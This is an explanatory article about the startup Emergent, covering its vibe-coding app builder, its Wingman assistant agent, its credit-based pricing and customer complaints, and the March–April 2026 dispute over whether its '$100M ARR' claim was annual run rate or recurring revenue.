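# Emergent's Wingman agent and its $100 million revenue claim

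## What did Emergent announce, and when?

Emergent is a software company based in San Francisco and Bengaluru. Its main product is an app builder. Customers describe a website, mobile app or business tool in ordinary language, and AI systems design, code and test it, then put it online. Twin brothers Mukund and Madhav Jha founded the company in 2024 and opened the app builder to the public in mid-2025. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm and one of Emergent's suppliers, says 80 percent of the app builder's users have never written a line of code. Mukund Jha put the figure at 70 percent in July 2026.

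Emergent made three announcements in early 2026 that later accounts tend to conflate. On 20 January it announced a $70 million investment. On 17 February it said its revenue was running at $100 million a year and released a phone version of its app builder. On 15 April it launched Wingman, a personal assistant that people instruct through WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. The $100 million figure therefore predates Wingman by eight weeks and refers to sales of the app builder.

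Emergent calls its revenue measure "ARR". Outlook Business' *The $100 Million Question* explains that this can mean either annual recurring revenue (what customers have committed to pay over a year) or annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year). Emergent uses run rate, the looser of the two.

### Vibe coding and agents

Vibe coding means making software by describing it in plain language while AI writes the code. The user types or speaks a few sentences, looks at the result and asks for changes. Emergent gives the example of a jewellery-store owner in Michigan who made an app so that staff in 50 shops could price repairs the same way, and who now sells software to other jewellers. The practice spread quickly, and Collins Dictionary chose "vibe coding" as its Word of the Year for 2025.

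How much time Emergent saves depends on what counts as finished. The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*, a profile of Emergent, describes projects that take seconds instead of hours or days, which may be true of a first draft. Anthropic's *Emergent builds autonomous coding agents with Claude* says a job that would take a freelancer two weeks takes two hours. Mukund Jha has told reporters about a car detailer in Florida who needed four days to rebuild a website, which is still quick for someone who might otherwise have hired a developer.

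An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in other software to complete a task. A chatbot can draft a meeting invitation, but an agent with access to the calendar can also find a free hour, send the invitation and move the meeting when a guest declines. An agent can also start work without a new request. SiliconANGLE's *Emergent launches Wingman* (2026) describes an assistant that does so at set times, or when a message or email arrives.

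Both of Emergent's products rely on agents. In the app builder, agents write code, run tests and fix what fails, mostly inside a cloud workspace that Emergent controls. Wingman's agents work in the customer's email, calendar and business accounts, where a mistake can reach a colleague or client before the customer sees it.

### From a testing tool to an app builder

Mukund Jha, Emergent's chief executive, worked at Google and then co-founded Dunzo, an Indian delivery firm, where he was chief technology officer. Madhav Jha is Emergent's chief technology officer. He earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Penn State and held a research fellowship at Sandia National Laboratories. According to Y Combinator's *Emergent*, he was also a founding member of the research team behind SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running machine-learning models.

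Madhav told AWS that the brothers had wanted to start something together for years. At first they planned only to automate the job of clicking through an application before its release to check that the buttons, forms and menus work, which developers find slow and dull. They took that plan into the summer 2024 intake of Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator that invests in young companies and coaches them.

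They dropped the plan on the first day. To test an application, an AI system has to navigate the screens and work out what each part is supposed to do. In a customer story that Anthropic published, Mukund says a system that can understand an application that well might as well build one. The brothers told Y Combinator they now wanted to automate all of software development, and the accelerator helped them think through the new direction.

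About six months of research followed. Madhav says the resulting coding agent reached first place on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on fixing real bugs from open-source projects. But the brothers had no customers. They first tried selling to large companies, which take months to decide, so feedback on the product was slow. In January 2025 they changed course again and built a website that let anyone use the agent. Mukund calls these the company's "three lives": the testing product, the coding agent for large companies, and the builder for people who do not code.

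Nearly all of this history comes from the founders and was published by companies with a stake in Emergent's success. Y Combinator is an investor, AWS sells Emergent computing capacity, and Anthropic supplies the Claude models that write its code. The accounts agree on the order of events, which is somewhat reassuring. The claim of first place on SWE-bench is about a time long past, and Madhav himself qualifies it with "at that time".

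The app builder began as an invitation-only trial, in which users made more than 10,000 apps within two weeks. It opened commercially at the start of June 2025, and the company counts its later milestones from that date. On 24 September Emergent announced $23 million from investors led by the venture firm Lightspeed, adding to an earlier $7 million, and said it had passed $15 million in ARR within 90 days of launch. By mid-October, four and a half months after launch, ARR was $25 million.

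Sources disagree about Emergent's age and location. Y Combinator lists it as founded in 2024 and based in San Francisco, while Emergent's web post about Wingman calls it a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2025. The earlier year must be correct, since the brothers were already at Y Combinator in the summer of 2024; the app builder went on sale in 2025. The company recruits in both cities and puts San Francisco at the top of its press releases.

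### Three announcements in three months

Emergent announced on January 20 that it had raised $70 million from Khosla Ventures, SoftBank Vision Fund 2 and several earlier backers, and that its ARR had grown from $100,000 to $50 million in seven months. The company planned to spend the money on staff, product development and new markets. It did not mention a personal assistant. Together with the $7 million and $23 million raised earlier, the new round brought Emergent's total funding to $100 million.

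Four weeks later, on 17 February, Emergent announced "$100 million in annual run rate (ARR)", reached eight months after launch, and said the figure had doubled in a single month. This was earlier than expected. Kannan had reported in January, in *Emergent raises $70 million from Khosla Ventures and SoftBank Vision Fund 2*, that the company was on course to pass $100 million by April. The February release also gives Emergent's total funding as $100 million, which is easy to confuse with the run rate. Total funding is the money investors have put in since the company began, while the run rate is an estimate of what customers would pay in a year if they kept spending at the recent pace.

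In February, Emergent released a mobile app that lets people start a project by speaking into a phone, continue it at a desk, and publish the result to Apple's and Google's app stores. Early testers had already made over 10,000 mobile apps with it. Because the general release came on the same day as the revenue figure, the phone version can have added little to the $100 million.

Wingman followed on 15 April, with a press release, Emergent's *Meet Wingman*, about Wingman alone. The release includes a user count (more than eight million people in over 190 countries, up from six million in February) and ends with a list of investors, but it doesn't give revenue or the amount raised. The count covers users of the app builder, since Wingman had only just become available.

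Material published around the launch repeated the older figures. Emergent's web post on Wingman mentions the $70 million round and the $100 million in total funding. An automated news digest, *Buzzy vibe-coding startup Emergent is launching an AI agent*, lists Wingman's features, the $100 million run rate and the $70 million round within four bullet points. Business Wire, which distributed the press release, lists the January and February headlines below it. SiliconANGLE left both figures out of its launch-day report.

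Emergent announced the $100 million revenue figure and the $70 million investment before it put Wingman on sale. The accounts above are not false, but a reader who sees the figures together could easily conclude that Wingman earns $100 million a year, or that investors paid $70 million to back it.

| Date | Event | Annualised revenue announced at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Jha brothers found Emergent, join Y Combinator's summer intake and give up their testing idea on the first day | None |
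| January 2025 | They turn from large companies to people who do not code | None |
| June 2025 | The app builder opens to the public | None |
| 24 September 2025 | $23 million funding round | $15 million |
| 20 January 2026 | $70 million funding round | $50 million |
| 17 February 2026 | Mobile version of the app builder | $100 million |
| 15 April 2026 | Wingman | None |
| 15 July 2026 | $130 million funding round | $120 million |

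The July entry in the table is another funding round. Axios (2026) reported on July 15 that Emergent had raised $130 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, and the company issued its own release two days later. The $120 million listed beside it is a run rate that Mukund Jha gave reporters, according to The Next Web's *Emergent hits a $1.5bn valuation as vibe coding mints another unicorn*.

Emergent (2026) did not mention Wingman in its July release, which covered the more than 12 million applications people had built with its software and small businesses that cannot afford developers. Nor did it mention Wingman in a 2 November release naming the winners of VibeCon, a weekend contest in San Francisco where 175 people built business software. Mukund Jha talks of a wider ambition to make Emergent "the operating system for businesses", and AWS describes plans for agents that act as staff and take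 instructions over WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. In both releases, though, Emergent still introduced itself as a company that helps people make software.

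## How does Emergent's app builder work and earn money?

Emergent charges for the work its AI agents do while they build a customer's app. Customers pay with prepaid credits, which cost most of them about 20 cents each. They can't know beforehand how many credits a request will take, and many complaints about the product result from this.

### From a description to a working app

Sarathi-X, an electric airport-taxi service in Bengaluru, is the kind of small business Emergent wants as a customer. Its co-founder, who had no coding experience, used the app builder to make a website, a booking system, online payments, customer messages and the software that runs the service day to day. The co-founder described this nine days before the planned opening, in a June 2026 customer review, which Cochard (2026) reprinted in *Emergent Review 2026*.

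The customer starts by describing the app in a few sentences in a chat box, for example by saying that passengers should be able to book a car to the airport, pay by card and get a confirmation. The customer also chooses between a full application, a phone app and a single landing page, and can select which company's AI model to use. An agent then asks questions to fill the gaps. In *Emergent no-code review*, a hands-on test for the technology site TechRadar, Cawley (2026) had to answer multiple-choice questions about features and design before any code appeared, although the original instructions had already settled some of them. Cawley still preferred this to other tools, which had added extra currencies to the same test project without asking.

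Several agents then split the job. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists Builder, Designer, Quality, Deploy and Ops agents that work at the same time. For the taxi service, they would need to build a front end (the pages a passenger sees), a back end (the server program that checks whether a car is free and takes payment) and a database that stores bookings. According to Emergent's *Platform Documentation*, the agents normally write the front end with React and the back end in Python with FastAPI, and they store the data in MongoDB. Many developers know these tools, so a business that outgrows the app builder could hire someone to take over the code. Paying customers can copy their code to GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

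While the agents work, the customer can open a preview, a temporary copy of the app that updates as the code changes. Other agents check the code for faults. Wheatley (2026), in *Emergent emerges as the latest AI unicorn after raising $130M in funding*, presents this automated checking as the main difference from rival tools, whose output human developers still have to check carefully. That is generous to Emergent, since Cochard advises a human security review for any Emergent app that handles sensitive data, which would include a taxi firm's record of who is leaving home and when.

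Emergent's *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)* gives typical build times of 30 minutes to two hours for a simple app and two to five hours for a medium one. Complex apps take several sessions.

Publishing the app, which Emergent calls deployment, takes another 10 to 15 minutes. Emergent's system packages the code and copies the data from the preview into a separate live database. It then loads the passwords and keys the app needs for outside services, such as a payment processor, and starts the app on Emergent's servers. Finally, it runs a health check to confirm that the pages load and that the back end responds and can reach the database. If the check fails, the app does not go live.

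Previews run on more powerful machines than live apps do, so an app that relies on a large software library, such as the data-analysis package pandas, may work in preview but crash once it is live. Updates can also cause problems, because Emergent replaces the code but leaves the live database unchanged. The agent cannot see that database unless the customer shares the logs. Someone who has never written software will struggle to diagnose these problems, and Emergent's guide is not much help. It still contains its writers' notes to themselves, including "have to explain what is compute". Customers will probably ask the agent for a fix, which costs credits.

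### What customers pay

Toolradar's *Emergent Pricing 2026* (2026) last confirmed the two main prices on 24 November 2026. The other details below come from No Code MBA's *Emergent Pricing 2026* (2026), a guide updated on 12 November by a site that earns commission on some sign-ups.

| Plan | Paid monthly | Paid yearly, per month | Credits included | Price per credit, paid monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
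| Free | $0 | None | 10, on the first day only | None |
| Standard | $20 | $17 | 100 a month | $0.20 |
| Pro | $200 | $167 | 750 a month | $0.27 |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Negotiated | Negotiated | Negotiated |

Credits pay for writing, changing, testing and debugging code, and can also pay for AI features inside the finished app. If the taxi service added a chatbot, the chatbot could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through a single Emergent key, and every conversation would use some of the taxi service's credits.

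Unused monthly credits expire at the end of the billing cycle. Paying customers can buy extra credits that never expire, at $20 for 100 or $500 for 3,000, according to Emergent's *Plans and Credits*. That page has no date, and Cochard found top-up prices only inside customers' accounts, so the prices may have changed. At these prices, Pro is poor value for customers who only need more credits. Spending $200 on Standard and top-ups would give them 1,000 credits, a third more than Pro includes. Emergent advises people who buy two or more top-ups a month to upgrade for a better price per credit, but by its own figures they would not get one. Pro does add faster machines, priority support and a larger context window, which lets the AI model take in more of the project's code at once.

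Hosting also uses credits from this balance. No Code MBA lists five tiers, at 50, 125, 225, 450 and 1,100 credits a month for each live app, depending on how much computing power it needs. At 20 cents a credit, that is $10 to $220 a month. One app on the cheapest tier uses half of a Standard customer's allowance, even if the customer makes no changes to it.

Emergent has published conflicting accounts of this charge. Its *Platform Documentation* describes a one-time charge of 50 credits per app, *Plans and Credits* describes 50 credits every month, and Emergent elsewhere describes hosting as "part of your plan". The monthly version must be correct, because Emergent tells customers they can shut an app down to stop "recurring charges", and outside pricing guides also describe a monthly fee. Publishing updates to a live app costs nothing extra, but customers pay for the agent's work on them.

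Debugging makes bills hard to predict. When an agent tries to fix a fault, it reads the relevant code, makes a change and runs tests. If the fault remains, it tries again. Emergent charges for every attempt, even when the agent is repairing its own mistake. In *How much does Emergent cost?*, Cochard (2026) cites a customer who expected a task to take 6 to 9 credits and paid 37.

Suppose the taxi service is on the Standard plan with one live app. Hosting takes 50 of its 100 monthly credits, and a fix that uses 37 leaves 13. A second fix of the same size would require another 24 credits, which cost $4.80 at the usual top-up price. If each fix had used only 9 credits, the firm would have finished the month with 32 left. These sums are small, but they grow quickly on a large project with stubborn bugs. One Reddit user reported spending 3,710 credits, over $700, on a single app.

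Customers can limit how many credits the agent uses by setting a maximum for each session, at which point the agent pauses. The default is 5 credits per run, and customers can raise it to 1,000, or about $200 of work. If the balance runs out, the agent stops writing, testing and publishing, and Cochard warns that a live app can go offline. A firm that spends its last credits on a minor bug could therefore lose a working booking page.

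Emergent sells more credits when its agents need more attempts to get something right, so rising revenue alone doesn't show that the product works well. But the company also has to pay for the AI models on every attempt, and annoyed customers may leave.

### What Emergent pays

Emergent's agents run on models that other companies own, so it has to pay an AI company each time a customer asks for something, whereas an ordinary software company spends very little to serve one more customer. AI companies generally charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and an agent working on a large project reads a lot of code. These payments are almost certainly Emergent's largest cost of delivering the service.

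Most of the money appears to go to Anthropic. According to AWS, Emergent moved its production AI work (requests from customers, not internal experiments) onto Claude Platform on AWS, a service that lets companies use Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's infrastructure. AWS calls Emergent the first company to run its entire production workload there. Some of that workload presumably runs elsewhere, since Emergent also offers customers models from OpenAI and Google.

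Emergent made the move to get more capacity. AI suppliers set rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and a fast-growing app builder that hits its cap has to make people wait. Madhav Jha told AWS that getting enough capacity was "extremely pivotal for our growth", and that it let Emergent market itself aggressively without fear of downtime. AWS published this as a customer success story, so it leaves out the disadvantages. If Anthropic raised its prices, or AWS had less capacity to offer, Emergent would have to absorb the cost, pass it on or move the work to another model. The app builder already supports several models, so moving is possible, but Emergent would have to test its agents again on a model that may behave differently.

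The companies have other ties, but these don't protect Emergent from a price rise. Anthropic and AWS each supplied a judge for Emergent's VibeCon contest in October 2026, and start-ups in an Anthropic programme can get 20 percent cashback on Emergent's Pro plan for six months.

Emergent has not published its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, so outsiders cannot tell how much of each credit it keeps. If, hypothetically, Emergent paid suppliers 12 cents for the work behind a 20-cent credit, its gross margin would be 40 percent, and a 10 percent rise in supplier prices would cut that to 34 percent. The real margin could be much higher or lower. Expired credits raise the margin because customers paid for credits they never used, while free trials lower it.

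The Next Web reported in July that Emergent would spend some of its new funding on supporting apps that use open-source models, which anyone can download and run. That could make the AI features in customers' apps cheaper. The plan does not involve ending the use of Claude to write the code.

### Who uses it, and how many apps survive

Emergent supplied all the usage figures in this part, mostly through interviews with Mukund Jha. The company says 70 percent of users had never coded. Small and medium-sized businesses bring in a similar share of revenue, and North America, Europe and the rest of the world each contribute a third. The businesses use the app builder for customer records, stock control and similar routine work. A roofer in Ohio replaced five tools with one system. The runner-up at VibeCon was a pricing assistant for independent furniture shops, developed with help from a family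 store near Sacramento. It suggests counteroffers when a customer haggles, so sales staff don't have to ask the owner each time.

Jha told Outlook Business in July 2026 that many of the more than 12 million applications were hobby projects and that more than 100,000 were live and in real use every day. That is a little over 0.8 percent of the total. About 30 percent of the live applications, or some 30,000, take payments.

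The share of apps that are live is so low, at under 1 percent, partly because the 12 million must include a great many experiments by people on the free plan, which doesn't allow publishing. The count of live apps also leaves out any that a business opens only once a week or at the end of the month. Still, the 12 million mostly measures how many people tried making an app, so 100,000 is the better guide to how many rely on what they made.

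It also casts doubt on another claim by Jha, who told Wheatley that more than half of the users without coding experience consider their software fundamental to running their business. AWS puts Emergent's total users at 8.5 million. If the claim covered all of them, roughly three million people would depend on software from a service with about 100,000 apps in daily use. Jha was probably describing a much smaller group, perhaps paying customers or survey respondents.

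If Emergent hosts all 100,000 live apps on the cheapest tier, they use five million credits a month. At 20 cents a credit, that is worth about $12 million a year, a tenth of Emergent's $120 million run rate. Hosting may bring in a good deal more than that, because some apps are on higher tiers and others are live without daily use. But Emergent probably earns most of its money while people are building and fixing apps, which is less steady income than a monthly hosting fee.

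### Reviews and complaints

Cawley's review, which TechRadar published on 1 July 2026, is the most useful independent test because it timed several products on the same task. Each had to build a small web page that shows how much of a cryptocurrency a given budget would buy in dollars, pounds and euros. Emergent produced an attractive page that worked well on phones and computers. It took 17 minutes, three times as long as the next slowest tool, Replit, and nearly used up the free credits. Cawley also found that Emergent has fewer connections to other business software than some rivals, and concluded that it had "slipped behind the competition".

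Building one small calculator is weak evidence of how well the app builder handles a booking system. Emergent's extra planning and testing might be worthwhile on a bigger job, where a fast first draft matters less. HostAdvice's *Emergent Review 2026*, also a hands-on review, was far more favourable and concluded that Emergent turns complex ideas into applications ready for real customers.

Cochard gave Emergent 3.4 out of 5, with 4.4 for features and 2.4 for value for money. Cochard did not buy a subscription and based the rating on documentation and other people's reviews. The low mark for value is more believable because Cochard's site earns commission when readers sign up for Emergent, which gives Cochard little reason to exaggerate the problems.

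Customers are sharply divided. Cochard puts Emergent's score on the review site Trustpilot at about 2.7 out of 5, with half of the reviewers giving one star, nearly always over money. They describe unexpected charges, locked accounts and weeks of automated replies. One reported losing around 1,000 credits when a billing cycle ended, as Emergent's terms provide, though the customer evidently didn't expect it. In late October 2026 another wrote that Emergent had taken $20 and then asked for more money for credits. People with long projects complain that the agent forgets earlier decisions or rewrites files without being asked.

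Cochard acknowledges that angry customers are more likely than contented ones to post on such sites. The favourable reviews are also specific. Some people paid a few hundred dollars for software that developers had quoted in the thousands. The founder of a planned web-design business praised Emergent's support staff for answering quickly and adding free credits to help the business.

Refunds are harder to get. CostBench (2026), a software-pricing guide, lists the lack of refunds for spent credits among Emergent's hidden costs. Several customers said Emergent refused to refund even unused credits, and Cochard found no refund policy on the pricing page. Someone who spends 37 credits on failed repairs is therefore unlikely to get the money back.

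In July, Mukund Jha admitted to reporters that design is a weakness of the app builder, that many AI-built sites look alike, and that the builder succeeds less often than he would like. Emergent plans to spend part of its $130 million on raising the success rate, which Jha did not disclose.

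## What does the $100 million figure measure, and does it hold up?

Emergent took in about $8.3 million in one month in early 2026, or roughly $100 million a year at that rate. Most critics accepted the monthly sum. They objected to the label "ARR" because many investors take it to mean money that customers have already committed to pay, and a year of signed contracts is worth far more to an investor than one good month.

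### Two meanings of ARR

Annual recurring revenue comes from the business of selling software by subscription, which investors call SaaS (software as a service). The seller adds up what its current subscriptions are worth over a year:

Annual recurring revenue = the yearly value of all subscriptions and contracts now in force

A firm with 1,000 customers on contracts of $1,200 a year has annual recurring revenue of $1.2 million. One-off charges, such as a set-up fee, do not count. Investors like the measure because most of the money should arrive even if the firm finds no new customers.

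Annual run rate starts from what a company has just earned. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, gives the usual calculation:

Annual run rate = revenue in the latest month × 12

If the same 1,000 customers pay $100 a month and buy nothing else, the run rate is also $1.2 million. If they spend an extra $50,000 on one-off purchases in December, revenue for that month rises to $150,000 and the run rate to $1.8 million, while annual recurring revenue stays at $1.2 million. The higher figure would be a fair forecast only if customers made the same extra purchases every month.

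Formal accounting standards govern revenue but not ARR, for which finance teams have only common practices, according to OnlyCFO's *The "ARR" Guide for an AI World*. A private company can therefore choose its own method of calculating ARR, and outsiders may never learn which one it used.

Emergent disclosed that it meant run rate, although the headline of its February release said only "$100M ARR". Some outlets soon dropped the distinction. DigitalToday and The Daily Star's *Vibe coding platform claims $100M annual run-rate revenue in 8 months* both summarised the same TechCrunch article, but DigitalToday called the figure "annual recurring revenue". eChai Ventures' *Emergent Labs Lands $23M as Its Vibe-Coding Platform Crosses a Million Builders* had already described the $15 million claim of September 2025 as "recurring revenue". Emergent's use of "ARR" invites this mistake because the abbreviation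 can stand for either term.

### One month times twelve

Mukund Jha gave the monthly figure to Moneycontrol, an Indian business news site. As Outlook Business reports it, revenue was roughly $8.3 million to $8.4 million in a month:

$8.3 million × 12 = $99.6 million

$8.4 million × 12 = $100.8 million

At the lower end, Emergent was just short of $100 million, but the difference is too small to matter. A more serious question is how much of the money will come in again next month.

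Subscriptions renew until the customer cancels, but a customer who has finished an app may never buy extra credits again. Emergent has not said how much of its revenue comes from each.

Emergent reported about 150,000 paying customers in February, and its cheapest plan costs $20 a month. If they all paid full price for that plan, subscriptions would bring in $3 million a month, or $36 million a year. Customers on the $200 plan would raise that total, and discounts for paying yearly would lower it. Annual subscription revenue could easily be $50 million, but subscriptions alone would reach $100 million only if a great many customers were on the expensive plan. Most subscribers can presumably leave at the end of any month, so a strict investor would not treat even the $36 million as committed.

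The effect of small monthly changes is easiest to see with an invented company. Call it Larkspur, and suppose that it earned $8.3 million last month. Its revenue over the next twelve months is the sum of twelve monthly amounts, each of them a fixed percentage above or below the one before:

Next year's revenue = 8.3 × [(1 + g) + (1 + g)² + … + (1 + g)¹²] million dollars

Here g is the monthly change, so g is 0.05 for growth of 5 percent and −0.05 for a fall of 5 percent.

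| Monthly change in revenue | Revenue over the next twelve months | Revenue in the twelfth month | Run rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $99.6 million | $8.3 million | $99.6 million |
| Falls 5 percent | $72.5 million | $4.5 million | $53.8 million |
| Grows 5 percent | $138.7 million | $14.9 million | $178.9 million |

In all three cases, Larkspur could truthfully announce a run rate of $99.6 million today, but its actual revenue for the year would vary by $66 million. Five percent is arbitrary, and modest for a young company. Emergent probably earns most of its money while people are building and fixing apps, so a rush of new builders could lift revenue for a month or two and then fade.

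### From $15 million to $100 million

Emergent announced a new run rate every few weeks or months. Dividing each by twelve gives the monthly revenue behind it.

| Date | Run rate | Implied monthly revenue | Change since the previous claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | $15 million | $1.25 million | None |
| Mid-October 2025 | $25 million | $2.1 million | Up 67 percent in three weeks |
| 20 January 2026 | $50 million | $4.2 million | Up 100 percent in 14 weeks |
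| 17 February 2026 | $100 million | $8.3 million | Up 100 percent in four weeks |
| 15 July 2026 | $120 million | $10 million | Up 20 percent in 21 weeks |

Accounts differ on when Emergent reached $25 million. Sacra says December 2025. Claw Times, citing Moneycontrol, says January 2026 and adds that the figure doubled to $50 million within days. If the January date were right, Emergent's revenue would have quadrupled in well under two months. The October date is more plausible because nobody could have reported a January milestone in October, while later articles can repeat an old number.

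The last doubling is remarkable whichever timeline is used. Emergent had not expected it until April. To double in four weeks, it had to add about $4.2 million of monthly revenue, as much as it had built up since its commercial launch. The February release contains no explanation for the jump, which could have come from new customers, heavier spending by existing ones, a promotion, or a combination of these.

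The table also allows a rough estimate of how much Emergent had earned by the time it announced $100 million. If revenue never fell, and ran at the next claimed annual rate throughout each period, Emergent would have earned about $5 million from June to late September, $1.5 million by mid-October, $13 million by mid-January and $8.3 million in the final month, or around $28 million in total. The real total was probably lower because revenue was climbing through each period, so Emergent had earned perhaps a quarter of $100 million in its first eight months on sale. The company was growing very fast, but someone who reads the headline "$100M ARR in 8 months" could easily assume that customers had already paid $100 million.

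### What a typical customer pays

Dividing $8.3 million by 150,000 paying customers gives an average of about $55 each for the month, nearly three times the price of the Standard plan. A minority of customers pay most of the money, so the average misleadingly suggests an audience of small businesses that buy a few rounds of extra credits.

The split comes from a statement Emergent made during the dispute. The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, reported it in the ETtech article *What Emergent’s ARR reveals about AI’s numbers game*, which Infinity Compliance reposted. Emergent said that 65 to 70 percent of its monthly revenue came from "power users", whom it described as small businesses and new ventures that spend more than $300 and stay active for weeks or months. It added that their share of revenue was growing and that their spending more than doubled from the first month within a couple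 of months.

Emergent didn't say whether the $300 was a monthly amount. If it was, the numbers fit together well. Power users would account for $5.4 million to $5.8 million of the $8.3 million, so there could be at most about 19,000 of them, or 13 percent of paying customers. The other 131,000 or so would pay the remaining $2.5 million to $2.9 million, or $19 to $22 each, which is about the price of a Standard subscription.

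On this reading, Emergent has a large, fairly steady base of $20 subscriptions and a much smaller group of heavy users whose purchases make up two-thirds of the total. The run rate depends mainly on how long those heavy users keep building.

Emergent said power users had "high retention rates", meaning that few of them leave. This is partly true by definition, because a customer who tries the app builder for a week and gives up never becomes a power user. An investor judging how durable the revenue is would want to know how many of the customers who first paid in, say, January were still paying in April. The claim that power users double their spending has the same weakness if Emergent counted only those who stayed. The doubling may also reflect customers in the middle of a big project, when their bills are highest.

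### The dispute of March and April

People were already arguing about ARR before Emergent's announcement. In September 2025 a venture capitalist told Fortune (2025) that much of what AI start-ups reported was "essentially vibe revenue" and contrasted it with a data-centre contract signed by Google. The investor meant that a customer trying a new tool this month may stop using it the next.

Emergent became the main Indian example on 28 March 2026. The Morning Context's *Emergent’s ARR is all smoke and mirrors* (2026) made the strongest attack, saying that the $100 million claim "does not quite add up". Others called the claim "vibe accounting". Outlook Business explains that these critics thought Emergent had taken revenue from one strong month, perhaps helped by discounts or unusually heavy use, and made it sound as dependable as contracted revenue. They did not think the company had invented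 the figure.

Jha replied that the $8.3 million to $8.4 million was "money that has hit our bank". This is a good answer to the suspicion that Emergent was counting unsigned deals or free trials. But the main complaint was that the money might not keep coming, and his reply does not show that it will.

It also leaves a smaller question open. Customers can pay in advance, so the cash "in the bank" from a given month can differ from the revenue earned in that month. A customer who buys a year of the Standard plan pays $204 at once, but under ordinary accounting Emergent earns $17 of that in the first month and the rest over the next eleven months. If a company counted the whole $204 as one month's revenue and multiplied it by twelve, it would add $2,448 to its run rate for a customer who pays $204 a year. There is no evidence that Emergent did this, and both Jha and the company described the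 figure as revenue.

Four well-known investors joined the argument, and all four had money in Emergent through their funds.

Vinod Khosla, founder of Khosla Ventures, which co-led the $70 million round in January, argued that companies now measure ARR in many ways but that nobody can dispute the cash they collect. Like Jha's reply, this supports the monthly figure but doesn't address whether multiplying it by twelve is justified.

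Lightspeed supplied $13 million of the $23 million that Emergent raised in September 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Agentic AI Start-Up Emergent Raises $23 Mn in Series A from Lightspeed*. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed India, said investors should look at how many tokens customers consume. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Token consumption shows that customers are using the product, but it also rises when an agent retries its own failed repairs.

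Girish Mathrubootham co-founded the business-software company Freshworks and, later, Together Fund, one of Emergent's earliest backers. He thought outsiders were reading too much into a private company's numbers and should let the founders get on with their work. His argument would be more persuasive if the number had leaked, but Emergent put it in the headline of a press release to attract attention, so it is fair to ask how the company calculated it.

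The most careful defence came from Manav Garg, an Emergent backer who nonetheless agreed with the critics on the main point. Garg co-founded Together Fund with Mathrubootham and joined Emergent's board in June, as Whalesbook's *Emergent Eyes $1.5B Valuation as Manav Garg Joins Board* reports. He praised Emergent's growth on X but also asked what the real number was. He told The Economic Times that there is "a clear difference between actual revenue and annualised run rate". He considers actual revenue the primary measure for a company like Emergent. The run rate, which he called "useful directionally", gives a sense of current scale when the numbers change every week. Garg also pointed out that Emergent mixes subscriptions with usage-based credits, which makes its figure a run rate and not ARR in the older sense.

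All four stood to gain if other investors took the $100 million seriously, since that would raise the value of their funds' shares. But they had better information than most of the people arguing with them. Venture funds normally see a company's internal accounts, and all three firms would have had reason to check Emergent's revenue before investing. Their confidence is some evidence that the monthly revenue was real, but much weaker evidence about the following year's revenue, which they could only guess at.

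An unnamed venture capitalist gave The Economic Times a less flattering explanation of why start-ups prefer run rates. Young companies that burn a lot of cash need a number that shows rapid growth to help them raise the next round and pay for more customers. Indian online shops did the same a decade ago with gross merchandise value, the total price of everything sold through a site, although most of that money went to the sellers. Infinity Compliance's copy of the article adds that Eternal, the publicly traded owner of the delivery services Zomato and Blinkit, switched in 2025 to a headline figure that subtracts discounts. Start-ups tend to adopt stricter measures once they have public shareholders, and Emergent is still privately held.

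### Anthropic's court filing

Anthropic, Emergent's main supplier of AI models, had set off a similar argument a few weeks earlier. In March it sued the US government for labelling it a supply-chain risk. To show how much business was at stake, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that Anthropic's revenue since it began selling products was "exceeding $5 billion to date". The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces the statement. Days before Rao's statement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) had reported a run rate above $19 billion.

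Both figures can be correct. In a forum thread started by latinodev, another user quoted an explanation from Reuters Breakingviews, a financial commentary service. The $5 billion was revenue that Anthropic had earned from 2023 to December 2025. The $19 billion was a projection from a few recent weeks, during which sales were growing extremely fast. Anthropic calculates it in two parts:

Run-rate revenue = usage revenue from the last 28 days × 13 + monthly subscription revenue × 12

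Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so the formula covers almost exactly a year and avoids comparing a short February with a long March. It also treats subscriptions separately from usage, which varies more. Emergent sells both too, and if it published the two parts separately, outsiders could see how much of the $100 million came from customers on a regular plan.

Anthropic's run rate was far too low as a forecast. According to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), the company's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second. Sacra reports that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times the $9.863 billion Anthropic spent on computing, or about $17 billion. Anthropic therefore took in around $28.5 billion in the six months from April to September, 50% more than the $19 billion its March run rate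 implied for a full year.

This is Larkspur's third case on an enormous scale. A run rate overstates future revenue if sales fall and understates it if they keep rising, so not every run rate is an exaggeration. But Anthropic's success doesn't make Emergent's figure more reliable, because the two companies have different products and customers.

Outsiders can also check Anthropic's numbers in a way they can't check Emergent's, because Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives a total that matches the sum of the first two quarters.

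Venture Intelligence's *AI coding startup Emergent raises $130-M* puts the operating income of Emergent Labs at about 3 crore rupees (roughly $350,000) for the 2025 financial year. This is the closest thing to accounts for Emergent, but it can't be used to test a claim about February 2026. Indian financial years normally end in March, so this one would have closed before the app builder went on sale.

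### Margins, retention and concentration

Investors with no stake in Emergent mostly wanted numbers other than the $100 million figure. Gopal Jain runs Gaja Capital, which is not among Emergent's listed backers. He told Outlook Business that usage-based pricing often suits AI companies, and that the quality of their revenue depends on gross margin, retention and customer concentration.

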